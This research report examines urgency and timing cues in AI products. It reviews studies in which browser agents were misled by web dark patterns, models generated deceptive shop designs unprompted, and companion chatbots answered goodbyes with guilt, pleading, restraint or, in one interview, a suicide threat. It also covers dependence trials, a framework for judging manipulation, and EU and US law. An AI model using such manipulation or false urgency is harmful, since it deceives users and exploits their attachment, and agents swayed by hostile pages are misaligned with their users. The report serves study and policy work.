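| Claude Sonnet 4, using Magnitude | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenAI o3, using Browser-Use | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| People | 22.7% | 31.0% |

Magnitude and Browser-Use are programs that let a model operate a browser. With the dark patterns removed, the agents completed almost every task and never produced the unwanted outcomes.

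In one example, a scarcity warning influenced a model by making a product seem valuable, without any time pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that one would be "Soon Gone Forever!" With a small reasoning allowance, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose a different air fryer. With a much larger allowance, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the message "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought the advertised one. Across all types of dark pattern, raising this model's reasoning allowance from 256 to 16,384 tokens increased the patterns' success rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. OpenAI's o3 showed no such increase.

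Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found the opposite for urgency. They tested six agents on 16 dark patterns, and all six avoided both the urgency cue and the scarcity claim. People working alone always avoided the urgency cue and avoided the scarcity claim 90.9% of the time. With about eleven people per group, that means one person fell for the scarcity claim.

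Both studies tested GPT-4o, so differences between models alone cannot explain the gap. Tang and colleagues used only one task for each pattern, and their agents seldom recognised the tricks they avoided. Agents often took the first or cheapest option. In a task with emotional language, GPT-4o described its choice as "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". An agent with that habit will ignore an urgent message about the third product on the page, and may appear to obey one about the first.

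The *DECEPTICON* tasks, however, were probably harder than shopping at an ordinary online store. Models wrote the dark patterns and could revise them once to make them more effective after an agent had tried the task. Human checkers then discarded almost 70% of the results. An agent asked for "the best" air fryer also has little to judge by except the seller's claims. The researchers also collected 100 examples from real websites, but only four involved urgency.

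*SusBench* cannot settle the disagreement because its nine types of dark pattern do not include urgency. They do include fake social proof, such as invented reviews, which, like urgency, openly promotes a seller's claim. Guo and colleagues added these patterns to real shopping websites and found that agents and people both avoided them more than 85% of the time. In *DECEPTICON*, social proof worked on agents in 60% to 94% of tasks. This similar disagreement over a similar cue suggests that agents' susceptibility depends heavily on how researchers build the task.

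Urgency may be one of the easier dark patterns to defend against. Cuvin and colleagues added a warning about dark patterns to agents' instructions and, separately, had a second model inspect each page and flag anything suspicious. Both defences worked best against urgency and social proof. With the second model, urgency cues worked less than 20% as often as they did without it. For GPT-5, a reduction of that size would lower urgency's success rate from 76.8% to about 15%, below the rate for people.

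A person supervising an AI agent may not notice that an urgent message has led it to a poor choice if they never look at the alternatives. Tang and colleagues had participants watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent at work. None fell for the manipulation in the urgency or scarcity tasks, but some said they had looked only at the product the agent picked and had missed manipulative claims about the others.

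Both studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and current agents could behave quite differently. But more capable models are not necessarily more resistant. In a family of four Qwen models, dark patterns of all kinds worked on the largest model 73.7% of the time and on the smallest 38.5%.

### Shop pages written by models

Language models also build the pages where urgency cues appear. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models to write 1,080 parts of shop pages, including search boxes, shopping carts and banners for current deals. Four designers looked for deceptive features and found at least one in 55.8% of the parts and in all 72 deal banners.

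The most common problem was colour, such as vivid red or green buttons meant to provoke a reaction, so the figure of 72 is not a count of false countdowns. The models sometimes explained that they had chosen red to "create urgency or excitement". A red button may pressure users, but it doesn't indicate that time is running out, so calling it an urgency cue would stretch the term. The researchers also excluded JavaScript, the code that normally makes a countdown run, and they report no separate count of countdowns.

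Their comparison with Mathur's survey suggests that models used urgency less than human designers did. Social pressure, a category that includes urgency, scarcity, shaming and social proof, made up 14% of the deceptive features in the models' pages and 91% of those on human-made sites. The human-made sites also had a wider variety of urgency cues, such as low-stock messages. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different methods and examined different parts of the shops.

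The instructions required realistic text without placeholders but included no real offers to describe, so the models could still invent them. If a model wrote that a sale ended tonight, the deadline would be made up, and a shop owner who published the page unchanged would be making a false claim they hadn't asked for.

About half of the parts had a deceptive feature when the instructions favoured nobody's interests. Instructions to pursue business goals such as maximising sales raised the share by 15.8 percentage points, while instructions to follow principles of user-centred design lowered it by only 5.8 points. In a follow-up with 216 more parts, asking the models to respect human values worked better than telling them to avoid deceptive designs. Chen, Shen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 20 people used ChatGPT to create shop pages that would increase purchases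 or newsletter sign-ups. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and ChatGPT gave no warning.

Models can produce effective urgency cues on request, since Gemini models helped write the *DECEPTICON* tasks that later misled Gemini agents. To measure how often models do so unasked, researchers would need to count complete, working pages and check every deadline against the information the model had received.

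### Tests with real money

A better experiment on people would give them money to spend and let them keep what they bought. An assistant would describe the same products in the same words each time, but for some people it would add one sentence about when the price goes up. Others would read the same text on an ordinary shop page. Researchers would record what people bought, what they paid, whether they looked at alternatives, and whether they returned the product.

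Varying the deadline would help separate the mechanisms. If urgency works by preventing comparison, a one-minute deadline should have a much stronger effect than a one-day deadline. If people fear losing the offer, the effect should largely disappear when the assistant announces that the sale is extended. If they take the deadline as a sign of value, they should still rate the product more highly after that announcement. Inviting people back after the deadline has passed would show how quickly they learn to ignore false deadlines.

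Researchers would need about 1,770 people in each of two groups to detect a rise in purchases from 10% to 13%. To test whether urgent wording raises purchases by three percentage points more in a chat than on a page, they would need four groups of roughly 3,500, or about 14,000 people.

Agents are much cheaper to test. Researchers could show them two products of equal quality and price, and randomly vary which is listed first and which carries the urgent message. Running the same task without the message would show how often the agent picks each product anyway. Some tasks should also include a clear instruction, such as to choose the lowest price per litre, because abandoning an instruction to meet a seller's deadline is a worse mistake than using the deadline to break a tie.

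## Can timing keep people talking and make them dependent?

A message that arrives just as someone says goodbye can keep them chatting for another minute or so. It is still unclear whether timing can also make people dependent on a chatbot. The longest trials of chatbot use varied the chatbot's personality, its voice or the topic of conversation, but not when it replied or sent messages.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

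Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character, and many earn more when people stay longer. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells. People said goodbye in 23.2% of chats with the older chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of chats with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of chats in an earlier loneliness study. Goodbyes were more common in longer chats, and among some of the longest, more than half included one.

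The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies from each. After four exchanges in which GPT-4o played the user, the app received a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether its reply was manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish.

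The paper's headline figure of 37% is based on 374 of 1,000 replies from five apps and leaves out a sixth, Flourish. Including Flourish would lower the figure to 31%. The audit also used a simulated user with new accounts or fresh conversations, so it shows how the apps respond after a brief chat, not how often established users receive these replies.

Three experiments followed, with 3,458 American adults in their final samples (the paper's summary gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. The program then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

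| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
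| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if nobody had said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, and the hint of "one more thing" worked best. It added about 3.4 messages (3.60 on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply) and 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as up to 14 times more messages, which seems to count only the increase, since 3.60 is nearly 16 times 0.23. The multiple is so large mainly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost nothing.

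Suppose someone chats every day, says goodbye in 12% of chats, and always gets the hint, which never loses its force. Over a year it would cost them:

365 × 0.12 × 82 seconds ≈ 3,600 seconds, or one hour

A heavy user who said goodbye in half of their chats would lose about four hours. But the effect would probably weaken with repetition, as people learned that the "one more thing" was rarely worth hearing.

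### Why people stayed

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. In the statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people talking, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. Participants gave these ratings after they had already stayed or left, so some may have inferred their curiosity from what they had just done.

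The conversations also support the explanation that much of this extra engagement came from people trying to leave without being rude. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

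The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well after both lengths of time. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57.

A longer relationship might still make other tactics stronger. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a plea such as "I need you" draws on people's urge to look after someone in distress. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need help. If so, such pleas should work better on people more attached to the companion. The second experiment did not test this, because it used only the hint, and 15 minutes is too short for much attachment to form.

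Interviews suggest that leaving can be much harder in an established relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had started romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman recalled that her companion threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up. Another planned to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her reconsider. The study recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on someone with a mental illness in a book, so the threat may have come as much from that role as from the company's design.

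### What the tactic costs the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye to an imaginary app and the app's reply, and rated out of 100 how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the emotional neglect message and 74 after the restraint message. The last two messages also made people more inclined to criticise the app to others and to think the company deserved to be sued.

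The hint of "one more thing" scored 43 and had no measurable negative effect on any of these outcomes, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company therefore can't count on user complaints to reveal its most effective tactic. But participants read a single exchange in an app they had never used, and people who encountered the same tactic every evening might react quite differently.

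### The moment or the message?

The goodbye experiments do not isolate the effect of timing. Everyone got a reply straight after their farewell, including those who got the neutral one, so only the words varied. A matched-content test would keep the words the same and vary the timing. "I want to say one more thing" might hold people's attention just as well in the middle of a chat.

The moment probably matters, because a goodbye invites a reply and politeness makes that reply awkward to ignore. But participants said goodbye because the program told them to. They hadn't decided to leave, and they may have had nothing pressing to do next. The reply might be easier to ignore for someone with a bus to catch than for someone facing a lonely evening.

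The experiments also measured how long sessions lasted, not whether people became dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults' self-reported dependence on AI did not match some measures based on time spent. A person can chat for hours and stop easily, or may feel unable to get through the day without a ten-minute conversation.

### Being there all the time

Companion apps are always available and usually answer at once. De Freitas lists this availability among the features that could make users unusually attached to them, since human partners are often busy. However, the apps also offer sympathy and rarely criticise, so researchers cannot tell how much availability contributes to attachment just by observing users.

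Companions also tell users that they are always available. One of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed told her companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people instead. It encouraged her, then added, "But until then, you always have me." The reply was supportive, but it also reminded her that the companion was the easier alternative, just as she was considering leaving it.

The five-day experiment in Taiwan did vary response time, and younger adults were more eager to keep using the chatbot when it replied immediately. But wanting to keep using a chatbot is not the same as depending on it, so even this experiment doesn't show whether response timing makes people dependent.

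### Messages nobody asked for

A notification can interrupt someone who was not thinking about the chatbot. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion messaged her on her phone while she was visiting her boyfriend's city. It asked why she was with someone else "and not me right now", and said in another message, "I could be better".

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports field data in which users answered 22.4% of an AI companion's 428 unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 72.6% of its ordinary replies. But an ordinary reply reaches someone who has just written, while an unprompted message may reach someone who is asleep or at work. To measure the effect of unprompted messages, researchers would need to know how many recipients would have opened the app anyway.

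The companion sent fewer than 1% of the 56,289 candidate messages its software generated, mostly because a rule blocked themes from its last five turns. A company that removed such a rule could send far more messages, though users might then turn off notifications.

*WaLLM* (2025) reports that activity on a general-purpose WhatsApp chatbot rose on days when it broadcast messages to its users, but most users' final sessions also fell within the period of these broadcasts. The messages may have brought people back briefly and then annoyed them, or people may have been losing interest anyway. The study can't show which, because it had no comparison group that got no messages.

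### Streaks, surprises and teasers

A streak rewards people for returning on consecutive days. Replika offers a reward for logging in every day for a week, and users can spend rewards on clothes for their companion or furniture for its room. A streak sets a small daily deadline, and users can lose their progress if they miss it. They may therefore log in to avoid the loss even when they have nothing to say.

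Joshi and colleagues classify streaks as a possible dark pattern but do not estimate their effect. They accept that game-like features can be harmless and recommend letting users opt out. They also warn about *variable rewards*, which keep people coming back because they cannot predict when the next reward will arrive. A language model's answers already vary, and a company could make them more erratic on purpose. This concern about chatbots is plausible, but it is based on other products rather than on a measured effect.

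Teasers at the end of a reply resemble the hint in the goodbye experiments, because both withhold something to make people curious. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues looked for such tactics in several sets of conversations, including the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. They describe a common routine in which a general-purpose chatbot praises the question, answers it and then offers to do more, such as suggesting other ways to cook potatoes. Companion chatbots can be blunter, and one replied "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt" to a message that mentioned a nine o'clock curfew.

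A user who is offered more potato recipes knows what they would get, so they can decline without wondering what they missed. A teaser withholds that information. The goodbye experiments give some reason to expect teasers to prolong chats more than plain offers do, although Hiniker and colleagues give only examples and don't compare the two.

### What the longer trials found

Trials lasting several weeks can measure dependence more directly, but they have mostly tested the effects of the chatbot's characteristics and the topics of conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to typed chat, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

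People who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more emotional dependence, more problematic use and more loneliness at the end of the trial. This was a correlation, since the researchers set a minimum amount of use but did not assign people to different amounts above it. Dependence could lead people to use the chatbot more as easily as more use could lead to dependence.

Session length is a poor measure of dependence. In one trial, people with an expressive voice mode spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. But among people with similar amounts of use, those with the expressive voice reported less emotional dependence than those who typed. The advantages of voice faded as daily use increased. Voice changes the pace of a conversation, but it changes so much else that the trial provides little evidence about the effect of pace.

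A larger British trial varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, created five versions of an open model, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warm versions became less appealing over time. People at first found them 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold versions, but that lead fell to four. People still missed the warm versions more, and were about six points sadder at the end of conversations with them. Sadness rose over the month with every version, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so the approaching end may itself have made them sadder.

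About 23% of participants came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early signal of dependence. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. The researchers estimate that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern is far from a diagnosis of addiction. Because everyone had a short session on a fixed schedule, the trial could not show what happens when a companion is available at any hour.

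Other results suggest that companion chatbots may not be especially habit-forming for most people. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. De Freitas notes in a review of this research that a follow-up four weeks after the study found the word games more habit-forming than Replika. But the researchers assigned people to Replika, and someone who seeks out a companion because they are lonely may find it harder to give up.

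Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. During the experiment, some had used a chatbot every day for social and emotional conversations, while others had carried on as normal. The two groups showed no reliable difference in problematic use, but with so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Those who dropped out had also been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental-health condition, so the people most at risk may be missing from the survey.

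Why people used AI seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and later problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. This may be partly because the scale for problematic use also asks about turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Suh and colleagues also measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first.

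Severe cases may be too rare for any of these studies to detect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would include one or two such users, and a trial of 2,028 would include three.

### Reminders to take a break

A company can also use timing to help people stop, for example by suggesting a break after a long session, which some lawmakers now require. The design of the reminder matters. Joshi and colleagues object that ChatGPT's reminder favours "keep chatting". They also point out that the label on the other option, "This was helpful", doesn't make clear what choosing it does, so a user could reasonably take it for a request for feedback.

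That criticism concerns how the pop-up looks, not how people respond to it. A useful test would compare the current design with a version that has equally prominent buttons and with no reminder. It would also need to count total use over the day, because someone may close the chat at the reminder and open it again ten minutes later.

A timer may also reach the wrong people. If emotional use is a better warning sign than frequency, a reminder after an hour will often interrupt a programmer working happily and miss someone who turns to a companion chatbot for ten minutes every time they feel anxious. Letting users set their own limits would avoid some pointless interruptions, but people who find it hard to stop may be the least likely to set them.

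The simplest remedy may be for chatbots to let people leave. When Jessie answered a farewell with a plain goodbye, most people left within seconds, and Flourish's record in the audit shows that a commercial app can respond this way consistently.

### A trial of timing itself

A short experiment could separate the effect of timing from the effect of the message. People would chat with a companion for as long as they liked. In two groups, the companion would say it had "one more thing" to mention, either midway through the chat or in reply to the goodbye, and then make a scripted remark. Two other groups would get the same remark at the same moments without the hint. If timing matters, the hint should lengthen the whole session more after the goodbye than midway through.

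Testing for dependence would require a longer trial. Researchers could recruit people who already use an app with streaks and notifications, since it would be hard to justify exposing lonely people to new pressure for months. They would randomly assign participants to four groups, turning off streaks for the first, turning off notifications for the second, adding a well-designed break reminder for the third, and leaving the app unchanged for the fourth. The model and its instructions would be the same for every group.

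After six months, the researchers would ask about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and time with other people. They would also ask everyone to stop using the app for three days and record how many managed it and how they felt. They would treat minutes of use as a separate outcome.

In the one-year follow-up, about 6% of people scored above the midpoint for problematic use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two groups needs:

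people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 745

If a quarter of participants dropped out, as in that study, a trial with four groups would need to start with about 4,000 people. Detecting whether the rare attachment that OpenAI reported fell by half, from 0.15% to 0.075%, would take about 31,000 people in each group, so only a company with a very large product could run that trial.

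## When a timing cue becomes deceptive or manipulative

A timing cue is deceptive if it gives people a false belief, for example that a sale ends tonight. It is manipulative if it influences them by bypassing their judgement, which even a true cue can do. European and American law already forbids invented sales deadlines. The law is much harder to apply when software holds back a finished answer for a few seconds, because most of the relevant laws apply only if there is harm or a distorted decision. Developers' written rules don't settle the matter either, since they mostly cover what a model writes rather than when it responds.

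### Three tests

The *truth test* asks whether a cue, including anything it hints at, matches the facts. Someone who plants a false belief takes over part of another person's decision by making them weigh options that don't exist. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, extends the rule against deception to "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis". For example, an assistant that warns of two seats left at $200 misleads a traveller if there are forty more at $201.

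Truth alone is not enough. A designer can put an accurate countdown beside a long contract so that people sign without reading it.

The *disclosure test* is whether a cue would still work if people knew what it was for. It draws on *Online Manipulation* (2019), in which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. They contrast it with persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and with coercion, which openly removes acceptable alternatives. Manipulated people don't know what is influencing them, so they can't weigh or resist it. They lose some control over their choices, even if those choices turn out well.

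Other philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. A companion app that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" is applying pressure openly. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever moves people, whether or not it gives those people a good reason. On this view, a cue can be manipulative even when it is disclosed.

The disclosure test can check either whether an effect would persist once disclosed or whether the person would object to it. A surprise party fails the first version but usually passes the second. Anthropic uses something close to the second as a rule of thumb: if Claude expects a person to be upset on learning of the influence, that is "a red flag for manipulation". The second version also seems fairer for timing cues, but it relies on a designer's guess about what users would mind.

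The *own-aims test* is whether the cue helps users do what they want to do. Zac and colleagues similarly separate dark patterns from harmless nudges by a design's purpose and who mainly benefits from it. This explains why a bank may slow down a large transfer but a subscription service should not slow down a cancellation. The test's weakness is that companies easily convince themselves that users want whatever they are selling. Looking at who benefits can also mislead, because an honest advertisement mainly benefits the seller without manipulating anyone.

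When the tests disagree, it makes sense to start with the truth test, since a false cue that affects a decision is hard to excuse. The other two tests matter most for cues that are true or make no clear claim.

### Seven cases

| Case | Is it true? | Would it work if disclosed? | Does it serve the user's aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds of real reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the question needs it |
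| A finished answer held back for 9 seconds | Misleading to anyone who takes it for thinking time | As time to reflect, yes; as a sign of effort, probably not | Sometimes |
| An "analysing" label with nothing behind it | No | Probably not | Rarely |
| A fare that really expires tonight | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they want to travel |
| An invented expiry | No | Mostly not | No |
| An urgent, true warning to seek medical help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
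| A pause that users chose | Yes | They already know | Yes, while they still want it |

A delay for real reasoning is the easiest to justify, but it can still waste time if the question was simple. The display of that reasoning can also mislead users. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, users see some models' reasoning only in summary, if at all, and a summary can be inaccurate. A good display can make the wait useful. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show its plan at the start so that users can redirect it while it works, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

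The delayed answer is harder to judge because a pause contains no explicit claim, so whether it misleads depends on what people infer from it. Some participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues interpreted the delay as thinking, and a designer who adds nine seconds to create that impression is misleading a predictable minority. The same nine seconds could also give someone time to form their own view, so the truth test and the own-aims test can give different results.

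An "analysing" label turns the hint into a false statement. Even a designer with a good aim, such as getting people to take sound advice seriously, could use a true message instead, perhaps the AI's record on similar questions.

An assistant that mentions a real fare deadline helps the traveller, who could otherwise pay more. The case is harder when an airline ends the fare tonight purely to hurry people. The deadline is still real, and knowing the reason for it changes little, because the price will still rise. It raises a concern only under the own-aims test, and a weak one, since sellers are generally free to set their prices. A traveller who has a day to compare flights has much less to complain about than one who has ten minutes.

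An invented expiry fails all three tests. Even if the aim is to push a friend who keeps putting off a trip they need to book, the assistant could do so honestly, perhaps by pointing out that fares on that route usually rise in the final fortnight, if that is true.

A medical warning can be urgent without being manipulative. If a user describes crushing chest pain, "Call an ambulance now" will rightly frighten them and cut short their deliberation. Anthropic allows appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant". A warning becomes deceptive if the assistant exaggerates, for example by telling someone with a mild rash that they have one hour to see a doctor. Even if the aim is kind, the claim is false, and the person may take the next warning less seriously.

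A pause is easy to justify when users choose it, get what they chose, and can change their minds. ChatGPT has let users select a thinking level since September 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced thinking time on two faster settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred quicker responses, and accidentally reduced it on the "Extended" setting as well. It restored that setting on February 4. For more than three weeks, users who had chosen longer reasoning got less than before and had no easy way to tell.

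### Can a helpful delay stay secret?

A defender of benevolent deception can reply that some delays help people only if nobody mentions them. Suppose users dismiss good answers as shallow when they arrive at once, but pay attention to them after a hidden nine-second pause. If they would be grateful for the better decisions, announcing the pause would only make it less effective. Products already contain many small design choices that nobody announces, including buffers that smooth out how text appears.

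The trouble is that a hidden pause would make wrong answers more convincing too. The science quiz from Srinivasan and Thomason's research on trust gives some realistic numbers. Each question had two options, the AI was right 71% of the time, and people working alone were right about 67% of the time. When a person and the AI disagree on such a question, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent:

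chance that the AI is right when they disagree = (0.71 × 0.33) ÷ (0.71 × 0.33 + 0.29 × 0.67) ≈ 0.55

If the pause led people to switch to the AI's answer 100 more times, whether or not it was right, about 55 of those switches would help and 45 would hurt. Only about 42 would help if the AI were right 60% of the time, and about 90 would if it were right 95% of the time.

The defence therefore gets stronger as the AI gets more accurate, but the pause still doesn't help people spot the bad answers. This is the carelessness that Klenk describes. Showing how often the AI is right on similar questions would encourage people to trust it more where it deserves trust. If the worry is only that quick answers look shallow, a true explanation of the speed may help, as *Explaining the Wait* suggests.

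Secrecy also prevents people from opting out, since someone in a hurry cannot switch off a pause they don't know about. If users later discover that some pauses were staged, they have a reason to doubt the real ones.

A notice before every reply would be tiresome, so a company could instead put one line in the settings saying that it slows some replies, next to a switch to turn the delay off. For text smoothing that lasts milliseconds, a note in the documentation is probably enough.

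### European law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

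The harm threshold excludes most timing cues. Adding a nine-second delay before a chatbot gives a recipe will not cause significant harm, and neither will a false deadline on a $20 purchase. A companion that pleads with a suicidal user to keep chatting instead of calling for help might well meet the threshold. The Act's preamble also includes harm that accumulates over time, so the ban could cover a design that gradually makes people dependent. Trials of chatbot use have not yet produced the evidence needed to prove such harm.

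Consumer law is much more direct about deadlines. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a "very limited time" in order to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. Authorities need not show that anyone lost money, and the rule applies to a trader's chatbot as much as to its web pages. It does not cover a true statement that a fare is about to expire.

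The directive's general rules might also apply to a false "analysing" label. They forbid misleading consumers in ways likely to change a "transactional decision", which the European Commission interpreted in its 2021 guidance to include continuing to use a service. A regulator could argue that the label led people to pay for, or keep using, an assistant that seemed more careful than it was. That argument would be harder to make about an unlabelled pause.

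The Digital Services Act bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces in general terms. Zac and colleagues quote its definition of dark patterns, which covers designs that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator does not have to prove intent. But the ban applies to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which make users' content available to the public. A private chat with an assistant does not obviously qualify. The ban also excludes practices that the 2005 directive already covers, including false time limits.

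The Digital Fairness Act, which could close some of these gaps, is not yet law in December 2026. The European Commission began preparing it after a 2024 review found that consumer law dealt poorly with dark patterns and addictive design. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, after which the European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on a text.

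### American law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect what they choose or do. A 2022 FTC staff report on dark patterns lists baseless countdown timers and false limited-time messages as examples. An invented fare deadline clearly meets the FTC's definition of deception, and an empty "analysing" label might too, if the FTC could show that it influenced people's decisions.

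In September 2025, the FTC also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered companies including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI to explain how they test their chatbots' safety as companions and limit harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry does not ban any particular tactic.

State legislators have moved faster. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Many follow California's 2025 law SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Typical provisions also restrict unpredictable rewards and manipulative design features for minors.

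These laws miss most timing and urgency cues. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial used it for only a few minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would never have appeared. Most proposals also exempt customer-service chatbots, the kind most likely to say that an offer is about to end. JCOTS adds that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague and that state attorneys general often lack the resources to enforce the rules.

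Protecting only minors is also hard to justify. Zac and colleagues, who favour rules that protect everyone, found that people were susceptible to dark patterns largely regardless of income, education and, to some degree, age. They studied purchases, not companionship, but JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors. JCOTS suggests that Virginia require break reminders for all users every two hours and ban designs that make leaving a chat harder than staying, which could cover manipulative replies to users who say goodbye.

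Congress had passed no chatbot law when JCOTS published its report in August. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require break reminders for minors after three hours. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

### Developers' written rules

Anthropic says that, whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should by default never "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", and its first example is "creating false urgency". Anthropic's honesty rules also exclude false deadlines that serve the user's interests, which that wording alone would permit, because they forbid even white lies. Honesty is not one of the seven absolute prohibitions that Anthropic calls hard constraints, but the company wants it to work almost like one.

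In a real emergency, where there is a risk to human life, Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the operator has told it to stick to another subject.

Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a caring friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to. The company accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is a version of the own-aims test. Claude would break this rule if it answered a goodbye with a hint of "one more thing" to prolong the chat. The same words would be fine if Claude had forgotten to mention a medicine's side effect.

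Operators may not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them, but this rule is hard to apply to urgency cues because Claude usually can't check what operators tell it. Anthropic tells Claude to follow instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason, and to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. "Tell customers that this fare expires tonight" looks like an ordinary instruction from an airline. If the expiry is invented, Claude may pass on the lie without any sign that something is wrong.

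OpenAI prohibits its models from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers" as a goal, and neither operators nor users can override this rule. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan. The approved reply compares the plans and says the free one may be enough, while the unacceptable one begins "You should definitely upgrade!" Pressing that user to upgrade before an invented deadline would break the rule even more clearly. The rule still allows a shop to use the model to sell its own products, and another example features an authorised car-sales bot.

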